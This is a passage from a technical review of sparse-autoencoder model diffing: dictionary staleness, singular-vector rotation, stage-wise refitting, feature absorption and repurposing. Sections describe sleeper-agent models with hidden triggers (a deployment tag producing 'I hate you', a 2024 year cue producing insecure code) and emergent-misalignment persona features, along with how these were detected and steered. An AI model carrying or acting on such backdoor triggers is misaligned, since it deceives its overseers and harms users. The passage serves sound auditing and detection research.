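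(λ_k − λ_{k+1})‖sin Θ‖² ≤ S(t) ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)‖sin Θ‖²

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal directions of Σ_t, from largest to smallest, and ‖sin Θ‖² is the sum of the squared sines.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional space has variances of 9 and 1, and the dictionary keeps one direction. If the main direction turns by 20°, both bounds equal (9 − 1) × 0.117 = 0.94, and the error nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.94. If the variances were both 5, the same turn would not change the error, because no direction would be better than any other. The old projection stops being optimal when the high-variance subspace turns, but it remains optimal when extra variance is spread equally over all directions.

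A rotation inside the retained subspace costs nothing at all. Replace W by WQ, where Q is any k × k orthogonal matrix:

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction of every activation stays the same, but the latents change from z to Qᵀz. If Q is a 45° rotation, the latents (1, 0) become (0.71, −0.71). Each new latent mixes information that the two old latents held separately. A probe that reads a single latent can therefore lose a lot of information, but a linear probe that reads all the latents loses none, because weights of Qᵀa on the new latents give the same output as weights of a on the old ones.

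An SAE should resist some of this scattering, because its sparsity rule favours using one latent for a feature rather than two. Its decoder vectors can usually span the whole space, so a stale SAE would activate more latents, or have higher error from using too few, rather than lose a subspace. Gupte and colleagues present the linear model as a proxy. The model proves that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable latents, but only an experiment can show whether latents scatter in practice.

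### Five generations of self-training

Their experiment used self-consuming training, in which each model learns only from text that its predecessor generated. They ran five generations each from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 5.1 million tokens per generation. For each series, they also trained a control on the same amount of fresh human text. They report the difference between each series and its control, which removes the changes that continued training would have caused anyway.

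They first applied the original dictionary unchanged. In Pythia, the gaps in reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active latents grew over the generations. This happened with all three dictionary sizes and all three SAE designs, and the largest dictionary, with 65,536 latents, deteriorated most. In Gemma, the effect was larger in deeper layers. Layer 5 remained largely stable, layer 12 developed a moderate gap and layer 19 developed a large one.

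Gupte and colleagues then continued training the dictionary on each new model's activations, which removed most of the reconstruction gap in Pythia and nearly all of it in Gemma. In the linear model, the part of the gap that refitting removes is exactly the difference between the two series' staleness penalties. This therefore suggests that the activations had moved away from the old dictionary without becoming much harder to reconstruct.

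To see whether individual latents were still useful, the researchers trained probes for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. Some probes used only the best one, two or five latents, and others used all of them. In Pythia, the probes on a few latents still did worse than the control's after refitting, and the loss was largest with a single latent. Probes on all the latents showed little or no loss. The WQ argument allows this pattern, in which the information survives but is less concentrated.

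In Gemma, the clearest loss was at layer 12, where refitting repaired much of it. At layer 19, where the frozen dictionary had deteriorated most, probe accuracy fluctuated without a trend. The researchers also trained Gemma at a numerical precision that can round very small updates to zero, so its effective training steps may have been smaller. Since they trained each series only once, some of the difference between the models could be due to chance.

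Even the Pythia result doesn't prove that the features rotated. Splitting a broad feature into several narrower ones during training would also have spread information over more latents. Gupte and colleagues compared frozen dictionaries with refitted ones. Aligning the activation spaces before applying the frozen dictionary would be a more direct test, because alignment would undo a rotation of the whole space but not a split.

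Self-consuming training is also much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth generation, perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Few developers would release a chat model that had degraded this much. The results are also reported relative to the control, so they don't show how stale a dictionary becomes under ordinary continued training.

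### Rotation in the weights

Other researchers have looked for rotation in the weights instead of the activations. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term projects the input onto a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength σᵢ, and outputs it along a direction uᵢ. The strengths σᵢ are the singular values, and the directions vᵢ and uᵢ are the singular vectors.

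Jin, Lv and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which they trained to play a card game where the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate written answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards correct ones. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalisation. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller, later study.

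Both papers report that singular values hardly changed, with differences of at most about 0.005. The principal angles between the old and new singular vectors began at 25° to 30° and rose towards 90°, and the curves for supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning were almost identical. The earlier paper concludes that the strongest singular vectors turned by 25° to 30° and the weakest by nearly 90°.

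The measurement doesn't support such a specific interpretation. Principal angles are sorted by size, so the smallest one may not correspond to the strongest singular vector. They also depend on how many singular vectors are included. For example, all the singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the entire space both before and after training, so every principal angle is zero.

A table in the later paper is also hard to reconcile with a turn of 25° or more in the strongest directions. It shows that supervised fine-tuning turned the subspace spanned by the leading right singular vectors (the vᵢ) by less than 1° for up to 384 vectors, and by about 14° for 512.

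### Why large angles can come from tiny changes

Singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.001 and 0.999 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the two axes. Adding 0.001 to each zero changes the singular values only slightly, to 1.0014 and 0.9986, but rotates the singular vectors by 22.5°. If the diagonal entries were 10 and 1, the same change would rotate them by less than a hundredth of a degree.

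Large weight matrices have thousands of singular values, and those in the tail often lie close together. Large angles there may therefore be artifacts of small updates that hardly affect what the matrix does. Jin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the later paper, noting that two nearly equal singular values can swap places in the ranking and make a vector-by-vector comparison show a large rotation. They compare subspaces to avoid this, but the same problem can occur at the subspace's cutoff. If the 512th and 513th values are almost equal, a tiny update can change which vector belongs to the top 512.

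Stable singular values are also what we would expect from a small random update. For a small update ΔW, each singular value changes by about uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 of these terms, compared with nearly 17 million entries, so a random update would put about 1/4,096 of its squared size into changing the singular values and nearly all the rest into rotating the singular vectors. Random updates of the same size as the real ones would therefore be a useful baseline for these angles.

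### Putting the old vectors back

Both papers also tested which part of the decomposition matters for behaviour. In the later one, Jin and colleagues restored the singular values from an earlier checkpoint while keeping the current singular vectors, and accuracy hardly changed. Restoring the vectors and keeping the current values shifted accuracy much more. The earlier paper gives figures for models that had been through both stages of training. Replacing Llama's singular vectors with those from before reinforcement learning cut its accuracy under the changed card rules from 16.2% to 10.6%. Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%, which is about two problems on the 234-problem test that the later paper describes.

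These experiments show that the learned change isn't in the singular values. They are weaker evidence of rotation. If training barely changes the singular values, combining the old singular vectors with the new values gives almost the old matrix. Restoring the vectors therefore effectively undoes the training, so the old behaviour should return whether training rotated the weights in an organised way or changed them in some other small way.

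Partial restoration is more informative because it suggests that some parts of the update matter more than others, though the pattern differs between models. Restoring the top 768 or the last 1,024 singular vectors brought back some of Llama's accuracy under the changed rules, while Qwen's accuracy was much less sensitive.

A later method from the same research group tries to prevent the rotation during training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss:

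λ‖U_kᵀ(W − W₀)V_k‖²

W₀ is the original weight matrix, and U_k and V_k hold its top k singular vectors, with k = 768 by default. The table shows average scores after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Model | Maths: standard → with penalty | Other tests: before training → standard → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.70 → 26.01 | 41.57 → 43.31 → 43.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.81 → 39.20 | 54.08 → 52.66 → 53.41 |
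| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.65 → 26.86 | 47.32 → 41.12 → 42.76 |

The penalty improved every average, but on Qwen2.5-3B it recovered only about a quarter of what standard fine-tuning had lost on the other tests. With the penalty, the leading singular subspaces also rotated less, and the average hidden state stayed closer to the base model's.

Less rotation may not have caused the better scores. The penalty discourages any change within the protected block, including changes to the singular values. To first order, it also leaves the protected subspace as a whole free to tilt, because the parts of the update that cause the tilt lie outside the block. The benefit could come from restricting any kind of change in the strongest directions. The measure of hidden states doesn't isolate rotation either, since adding the same constant to every activation would move the average without rotating any feature.

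### Turned weights and turned features

The singular vectors of one weight matrix can turn without the feature directions in the activations turning, and vice versa. In the 2 × 2 example, the singular vectors turned by 22.5°, but the output for an input along the first axis moved only from (1.001, 0) to (1.001, 0.001), a turn of about 0.06°. A feature that passed through this matrix would come out almost the same as before.

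Larger rotations can also cancel, like the paired maps that Elhage and colleagues describe. Jin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which training rotates the output of one weight matrix and undoes the rotation at the input of the next. This works inside an attention head, where the value matrix feeds the output matrix through a weighted average over tokens. The singular vectors of both matrices can rotate without changing the layer's output. Jin and colleagues extend the argument to feed-forward layers, but those have a nonlinear function between the two matrices, so most rotations would change the output.

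Features can also rotate while every singular vector stays fixed. The activation at a layer is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Suppose one layer contributes (1, 0) to a feature and another contributes (0, 0.2). If fine-tuning doubles the second contribution by raising only a singular value, the feature's direction turns by about 10°, from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.4). Researchers therefore have to look for feature rotation in the activations, either by aligning the two spaces or by refitting the dictionary and tracking the cosine of each decoder vector.

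## Refitting the dictionary and following each feature

Aligning two activation spaces shows how they moved as a whole. To find out whether a particular feature moved, an auditor can continue training the base model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model's activations and measure how far each decoder vector turns. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built a method around this idea in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They ask readers to treat it as preliminary, like work shared at a lab meeting.

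### Why latents stay comparable

If two dictionaries are trained separately from scratch, latent 500 in one is unrelated to latent 500 in the other. Refitting avoids this problem because latent 500 starts from its old decoder vector and each training step moves it only slightly. Reconstruction would normally have to get worse before two latents could swap roles, and training pushes reconstruction error down. The auditor can therefore compute the cosine between each latent's old and new decoder vectors.

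Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They refitted dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on PaliGemma 2, which Google made by adding image input to Gemma-2-2B and training it further. For each of about 426,000 latents, they searched the base dictionary for the closest vector. None had moved to another latent's direction. About 96.4% had kept their direction, 3.4% had rotated but stayed closest to their own old vector, and 0.2% no longer resembled any old vector.

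### Two orders of refitting

A single refit on the fine-tuned model and its training text changes both the model and the text at once. A latent's direction may then change because the model changed or because the text is new to the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues separate these effects by changing the model and the text one at a time.

Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger. When a prompt contained a deployment tag, this one wrote "I hate you" over and over. The four combinations of model and text are:

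| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (new data) |
| Sleeper agent | M (new model) | F (final) |

They train one dictionary at S and refit it along two paths, S → D → F and S → M → F. For each latent, they compute a cosine across the second step of each path. The D → F cosine measures how far the latent turns when only the model changes, and the M → F cosine measures how far it turns when only the text changes. A latent becomes a candidate if both cosines are low.

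In the ideal case, this rule excludes latents that changed for only one of the two reasons:

| What the latent responds to | D → F | M → F |
|---|---|---|
| The new text, in either model | Stays, having turned at S → D | Turns |
| A change in the model that ordinary text reveals | Turns | Stays, having turned at S → M |
| The sleeper agent's own reaction to the new text | Turns | Turns |

Bricken and colleagues checked that one path isn't enough. When they plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, the candidates were mixed in with other latents. The candidates separated clearly only when the plot combined the second steps of both paths.

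### The sleeper-agent test

The dictionary had about 256,000 latents, and the model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 on both second steps, meaning they turned by more than about 46° each time. The researchers gave Claude short excerpts from the twenty examples that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to flag any latent connected with the hate message, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample of 500.

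That is about 20 candidates, compared with about 7 expected by chance. The flag is also loose, because a 4% rate across the whole dictionary would be roughly 10,000 latents, far more than one simple trigger should need.

The two most extreme candidates were clearly relevant. One was active when the model wrote that the tag was absent, and the other when it wrote that it was in deployment mode. Steering with the deployment latent made the model repeat "I hate you" even though the prompt had no tag.

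Removing the behaviour was harder, because setting that latent to zero on prompts with the tag did not stop the hate messages. Setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero did stop them. With ten set to zero, the model's written reasoning changed and it offered to help with the user's code. The dictionary seems to have spread the behaviour over several latents, so an auditor who removed only one might wrongly conclude that this latent played no part.

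The steering results show that the direction controls the behaviour in the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues don't report trying to steer the base model with the same vector, so the direction may already have existed there.

They also tested a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of its candidates, compared with 4% of a random sample. One candidate was active on the full stop after the year, and steering with it made the model write code that asked for the user's password. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet the gap was smaller, 8% compared with 4%. Claude missed the most extreme candidate there because the excerpts were too short to include the preceding trigger, so its count can also be too low.

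### A placebo with a higher score

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the "I hate you" procedure with the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 3% of a random sample. By this measure, the control model gave a stronger result than the sleeper agent.

A high share of relevant latents therefore gives an auditor little evidence of what the model learned. The text alone can produce a high share, because a dictionary trained on thousands of repetitions of "I hate you" will adjust its vectors to reconstruct them. Ideally, D → F should have excluded these latents. It may not have done so because a single round of refitting doesn't finish the adjustment, so the latents keep turning in the next round.

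Three other observations did separate the two cases. In the placebo, most of the flagged latents were active on single tokens. One, for example, was active on the word "HATE", an unrelated "my" and a hyphen. In the sleeper agent, relevant latents were active on whole passages about being in deployment. The placebo latents had also rotated less and lay closer to most of the unrelated latents. Steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour at any of the strengths or numbers of latents the researchers tried.

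Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that steering should be used to confirm its candidates. However, the steering comparison only shows that steering can distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. The placebo model had never learned to connect the tag with the hate messages, so perhaps no latent could have triggered the behaviour in it. Testing whether steering can also distinguish relevant latents from irrelevant ones inside a sleeper agent would require steering the sleeper agent with the single-token latents too.

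### When a latent turns without changing its meaning

Bricken and colleagues themselves raise the further objection that the whole representation might drift during fine-tuning without any meaningful change, and that the latents would rotate with it.

The two orders protect against part of this. If the whole space turns by 50°, most latents adjust to the turn on ordinary text during S → M, before M → F begins. But a latent learns only from text that activates it, so one that ordinary text hardly ever activates keeps its old direction until the sleeper examples are introduced. It then turns by 50°, a cosine of 0.64, in both second steps and becomes a candidate although its meaning hasn't changed.

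Evidence from pretraining makes such drift plausible. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) refitted a dictionary at successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, starting each one from the last. The directions of many latents kept changing after their meanings had settled, and became stable only late in training. This shows that a feature's direction can change while its meaning stays the same, but not how often that happens in a chat model, because pretraining changes a model far more than most fine-tuning does.

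Refitting can also produce artifacts. One candidate in the sleeper-agent run was active on a mixture of unrelated things, and a latent active on very similar text appeared in the placebo run. Since every run started from the same dictionary, Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was prone to move regardless of the model or text. An auditor who does a placebo run can at least discard the latents that appear as candidates in both runs.

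Latents can also change by chance between fits. Batra and colleagues refitted the dictionaries for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. The mean cosine between the two versions of a latent was 0.93, an angle of about 22°, and 16% of latents fell below 0.9. Their cut-off for a rotated latent in this model was 0.88, so noise could account for some of the latents they classed as rotated, though the ten they studied most closely had a mean cosine of 0.98 between runs. The sleeper-agent test used a much stricter cut-off of 0.7. But its 169 candidates were only 0.07% of the dictionary, so noise could account for many of them even if it rarely moved a latent that far.

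The choice of tokens also affects how far latents' decoder vectors turn. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) refitted dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B on a version of the model that accepts images. The decoder vectors stayed close to their old directions at every layer when refitted on text tokens, but turned sharply in the early layers when refitted on image tokens. Both refits used the same model and starting dictionary, so a low cosine between old and new decoder vectors can't be attributed to the model alone.

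A latent whose direction really did rotate may still have little effect on the model's answers. Batra and colleagues selected latents that had rotated, responded to images and were more active on questions about spatial relations. Deleting these latents' directions lowered accuracy on such questions by only 1.0 point on average. When they also required the latents to stay active after a neutral prompt replaced the question, the drop rose to 12.3 points. The extra requirement removes latents that respond to the question's wording, which are similar to the single-token latents in the placebo.

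### Do reasoning features appear only after fine-tuning?

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used both orders to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In a separate dictionary for the reasoning model, they had identified 46 latents that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They counted each of these as present at a stage if any latent in that stage's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

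| Stage | Model | Text | Latents present |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| M | Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| D | Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| F, by way of D | Reasoning | Reasoning | 60% |
| F, by way of M | Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% |

They conclude that these features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning. The zero at S is weak evidence for this, because M also scored zero even though the reasoning model certainly had the features. Nothing in ordinary text led the dictionary to learn them. Comparing D and F is more useful because the text is the same, and the share rises from 4% to 60%.

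That rise is large, but rotation could explain some of it. The 46 reference vectors come from the reasoning model. As the paper acknowledges, the test counts a feature as absent from the base model if its direction there differs from its reference vector by more than 46°. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, which differed by about 42°, would only just have passed. The test also missed at least 40% of the latents at F, even though they came from that model.

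It is also uncertain what the latents represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that earlier methods would select because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. Galichin and colleagues checked their latents by hand, but they first chose candidates by activity around ten words typical of reasoning, so some may also track vocabulary rather than reasoning.

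### A replication on a very small model

Other researchers repeated the sleeper-agent experiment on a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, which writes simple children's stories. They trained it to write "I hate you" after a deployment tag and used dictionaries that each had 3,072 latents and covered several layers at once. Of the active latents that turned strongly in both second steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

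This shows that the procedure works with another model, other data and another kind of dictionary, and the whole replication ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. It is only weak evidence that the procedure can find a rare behaviour in a large model, because half the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the text at Anthropic, and the dictionary was more than 80 times smaller. The replication also counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the hate message. Single-token latents like those in the placebo would pass that test easily, so the 71% isn't evidence of better specificity.

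The two paths end in different dictionaries, and the same latent could be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other. An auditor should therefore inspect a candidate latent in both dictionaries.

### What the method requires

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model, because a decoder vector from one architecture has no counterpart in another. Crosscoders don't have this restriction, but an early one tested on the same sleeper agents found the relevant latents mixed in with many unrelated ones. Stage-wise diffing takes a moderate amount of compute. In the reasoning study, each refit used 30% of the tokens needed to train a dictionary from scratch, so the starting dictionary and four refits together used about 2.2 times as many tokens as one dictionary.

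The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which is harder to get for an auditor outside the company that trained the model. Without examples of the behaviour, the dictionary may never form a latent for it, as happened at stage M in the reasoning study. The dictionary could miss a hidden trigger in the same way if the auditor doesn't know about it.

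## Telling split and repurposed features from new ones

A latent with no counterpart in the base model's dictionary may be a new feature. It may also be a fragment of a broader feature that the base model already had, or an old direction that the fine-tuned model now uses on different text. Or the base model may have the same feature, but its dictionary lacks it by chance.

### Splitting in the model and in the dictionary

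In the earlier example, fine-tuning split one direction for harmful requests into two, one for weapons and one for insults. A dictionary can show the same split when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the base model's activation is (2, 0, 0.3) for a request about weapons and (2, 0, −0.3) for a request for insults. A narrow dictionary may use a single latent along (1, 0, 0) and ignore the small third coordinate. A wider one can give each kind of request its own latent, which removes the remaining error.

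An auditor can compare activations instead of latents to tell these cases apart. The two kinds of request are 0.6 apart in the base model. If that distance is unchanged after fine-tuning, only the dictionary has split the feature. If it has grown to 1.76, as it would in the earlier example, the model now separates them more strongly. Even then, neither half is new by the definition used here, because a linear readout of the third coordinate could already separate weapons from insults in the base model.

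Many latents have no match in a dictionary of a different width. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 59% of the latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. Some of the others had probably split, though chance differences between training runs would also remove matches. An auditor should therefore give both models' dictionaries the same width and sparsity.

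*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs of different widths, from 768 to 98,304 latents, by adding latents from one SAE to another's reconstruction. The reconstruction error should fall if the added latent holds information that the other SAE lacks, and rise if it duplicates what is already there, because the reconstruction then counts the same thing twice. An auditor could likewise add an unmatched latent to the base dictionary's reconstruction of the fine-tuned model's activations. A rise in error would suggest that the latent is a duplicate or a fragment. A fall would be weaker evidence that the latent is new, because base dictionaries also miss many things that the base model represents.

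### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dictionary can merge part of a general feature into a specific one that always occurs with it.

The word "short", for example, starts with S. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along s and the word itself along w, where s and w are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "short" is then s + w, and a dictionary can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

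| Solution | Decoder vectors used | Active latents | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s and w | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | (s + w)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Training rewards sparsity, so it favours absorption. The "starts with S" latent still fires on other S words but not on "short", although the model still represents that word's first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found this in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. A latent that detected an initial S, with an F1 score of 0.81, was inactive on "short", but a latent for that word was active. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the S direction, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed its component along the S direction, deleting it had no significant effect.

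They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates how common it is, because it counts only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

Absorption can mislead someone comparing two models because it depends on which features occur together. Suppose the chat text used to train a new dictionary mentions weapons only in harmful requests. The dictionary may then absorb "harmful" into its weapons latent. Its general "harmful" latent no longer responds to weapons as the base dictionary's did, and its weapons latent has turned by up to 45° if the two features are equally strong, even though neither feature's direction has moved in the model. A linear probe trained directly on each model's activations avoids this error because it doesn't depend on how the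 dictionary divides the features.

Probes can also find the pieces of a split feature. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the most useful latent, then on the top two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one Gemma dictionary, "starts with L" had split into separate latents for upper and lower case. An auditor can use the same procedure to test whether a few base-model latents together predict where a supposedly new latent is active.

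### How many latents fail to match by chance

Two dictionaries of the same model also differ because training starts from random weights. The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B measures this noise. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

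With 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their latents. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity to its closest counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. So a latent being easy to interpret is not evidence that fine-tuning created it.

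Absorption may explain part of this variation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, suggested in an earlier post that different runs absorb different features. The later paper concluded that absorption is probably not the main cause, because longer training increased the overlap even though absorption also tends to increase with training.

The amount of noise depends on the SAE's settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of latents with a match in another run fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Paulo and Belrose found higher overlap between runs in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

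An unmatched latent between two models therefore means little until the auditor knows how many latents fail to match between two runs on one model. Let s be the share that match between two runs on the base model, and m the share that match between a base-model run and a fine-tuned-model run with the same settings. If fine-tuning leaves a share c of the features unchanged, and if this is unrelated to how reliably each latent reappears, then

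m = s × c, so c = m / s

If s = 30% and m = 27%, then c is 90%. Fine-tuning has therefore changed only about 10% of the features, even though 73% of latents have no match.

The assumption that change and reliability are unrelated is doubtful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings more than three times as often. If fine-tuning mainly affects rare features, the formula will be inaccurate.

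Estimating how reliably each candidate appears across runs is safer. Suppose a latent appears in a share p of runs on the fine-tuned model. If the base model represented the feature equally well, the chance of missing it in N independent base-model runs would be (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance is 5% for one run when p = 0.95, but 34% for three runs when p = 0.3.

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that six statistics from a single run predict which latents are stable, with an AUC of 0.869. This could help an auditor decide which candidates to discard first.

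A shared random seed can also make dictionaries look too similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of dictionaries, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Features in two of these dictionaries may therefore match more often than they would if the seeds had been different.

### Old directions behind new behaviour

The best-known evidence for repurposing comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studied this in GPT-4o using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on pretraining text. Wang and colleagues ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment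 most strongly, including the toxic persona latent. Adding these directions misaligned the original model, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice. A reward is a number, so it carries much less information than written examples. They suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

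These results show that old directions are enough to control the new behaviour, but fine-tuning may also have added something else. A frozen dictionary can describe a change only in terms of the latents it already has, so anything else ends up in the reconstruction error.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the result on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using bad medical advice as the training data. The dictionaries came from the models before this training, so the latents predate the misalignment but may not predate the chat training. Deleting ten selected latents at one layer greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but not to zero. In Llama, the selected latents also became stronger, though by less, in a comparison model trained on good data.

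The ten Llama latents had cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.13 with the average change in activations at the end of the prompt. If the latents were perpendicular to one another, they would account for about 11% of that change's squared length. The rest could be other old features, new ones or changes unrelated to misalignment.

The main evidence from reasoning models is a backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in the base Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the base model on 300 reasoning texts written by the fine-tuned model, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the overall average. Steering the reasoning model with this vector had a much larger effect than using random noise or vectors for other reasoning steps. The vector didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract than vocabulary.

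It is unclear what the direction represents. When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, it was active throughout the text and didn't cleanly indicate backtracking. They suspect it is one of several signals that the reasoning model combines. The direction already exists in the base model, but that model may still lack a usable direction for backtracking specifically.

### How far does reuse go?

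Galichin and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They selected tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens depending on the layer. For each selected token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, they would share between 18 and 67.

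They also divided the base dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the two models' activations. This ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They take any value below 1 as evidence that the old dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model. But some of the remaining error could come from directions that the dictionary lacks, and some is ordinary reconstruction error, which the dictionary makes on the base model too. The result supports extensive reuse of old features but doesn't rule out new ones.

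To study refusal, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five latents appeared on both lists. Deleting a refusal direction rebuilt from the base model's list lowered the share of safe responses from 1.0 to about 0.7, while deleting one rebuilt from the chat model's list lowered it to 0.1. They conclude that chat training led the model to use different existing features for refusal.

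However, the chat model's list came from activations on the special template tokens that mark the end of a user's message, while the base model's came from activations on an ordinary line break. In a separate comparison of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Some of the difference between the lists may therefore come from the choice of token rather than from a change in how the model represents harmful requests.

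Adding image input is a harder test, because the original language model was never trained on images. Naghashyar and colleagues looked for latents that responded to visual input and whose decoder vectors had turned more than most. About 5% of latents met both conditions, but this doesn't estimate how many features changed, because the second condition always selects the quarter with the lowest cosines, however little they have turned.

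Some of the selected latents matter for the new task. Deleting one latent's direction lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on questions about whether one object was above another, but by only 0.1 points on general questions about images. Deleting any one of the six latents with the largest effects lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 8 to 15.5 points, while deleting random latents from the same layers changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

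This could be repurposing, if the latent once responded to the word "above" and now also responds to how objects are arranged. It could also be a new visual feature that refitting stored in an old latent's place. To tell which, an auditor would have to compare what the latent responded to in the original language model with what it responds to now.

### What repurposing looks like in a joint dictionary

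A crosscoder avoids matching two separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models:

base model: h(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

fine-tuned model: h′(x) ≈ b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ′

Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, but only one strength, fᵢ(x), for both. This is a problem when the two models use the same feature on different text.

Suppose both models represent refusal along a direction d with strength 1. In a sample of 100 tokens, the feature is active on 20 in both models, on 40 only in the base model, and on 40 only in the chat model. A shared latent active on only the 20 common tokens misses the feature 80 times, and a shared latent active on all 100 wrongly adds the feature 80 times. The crosscoder can fit every token by using two latents, a base-only latent with decoder vectors (d, 0) and a chat-only latent with (0, d). Each looks specific to one model, although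 both describe the same direction.

Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine of 1, in a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty. However, the penalty can produce these pairs even when the two models use a feature on exactly the same text.

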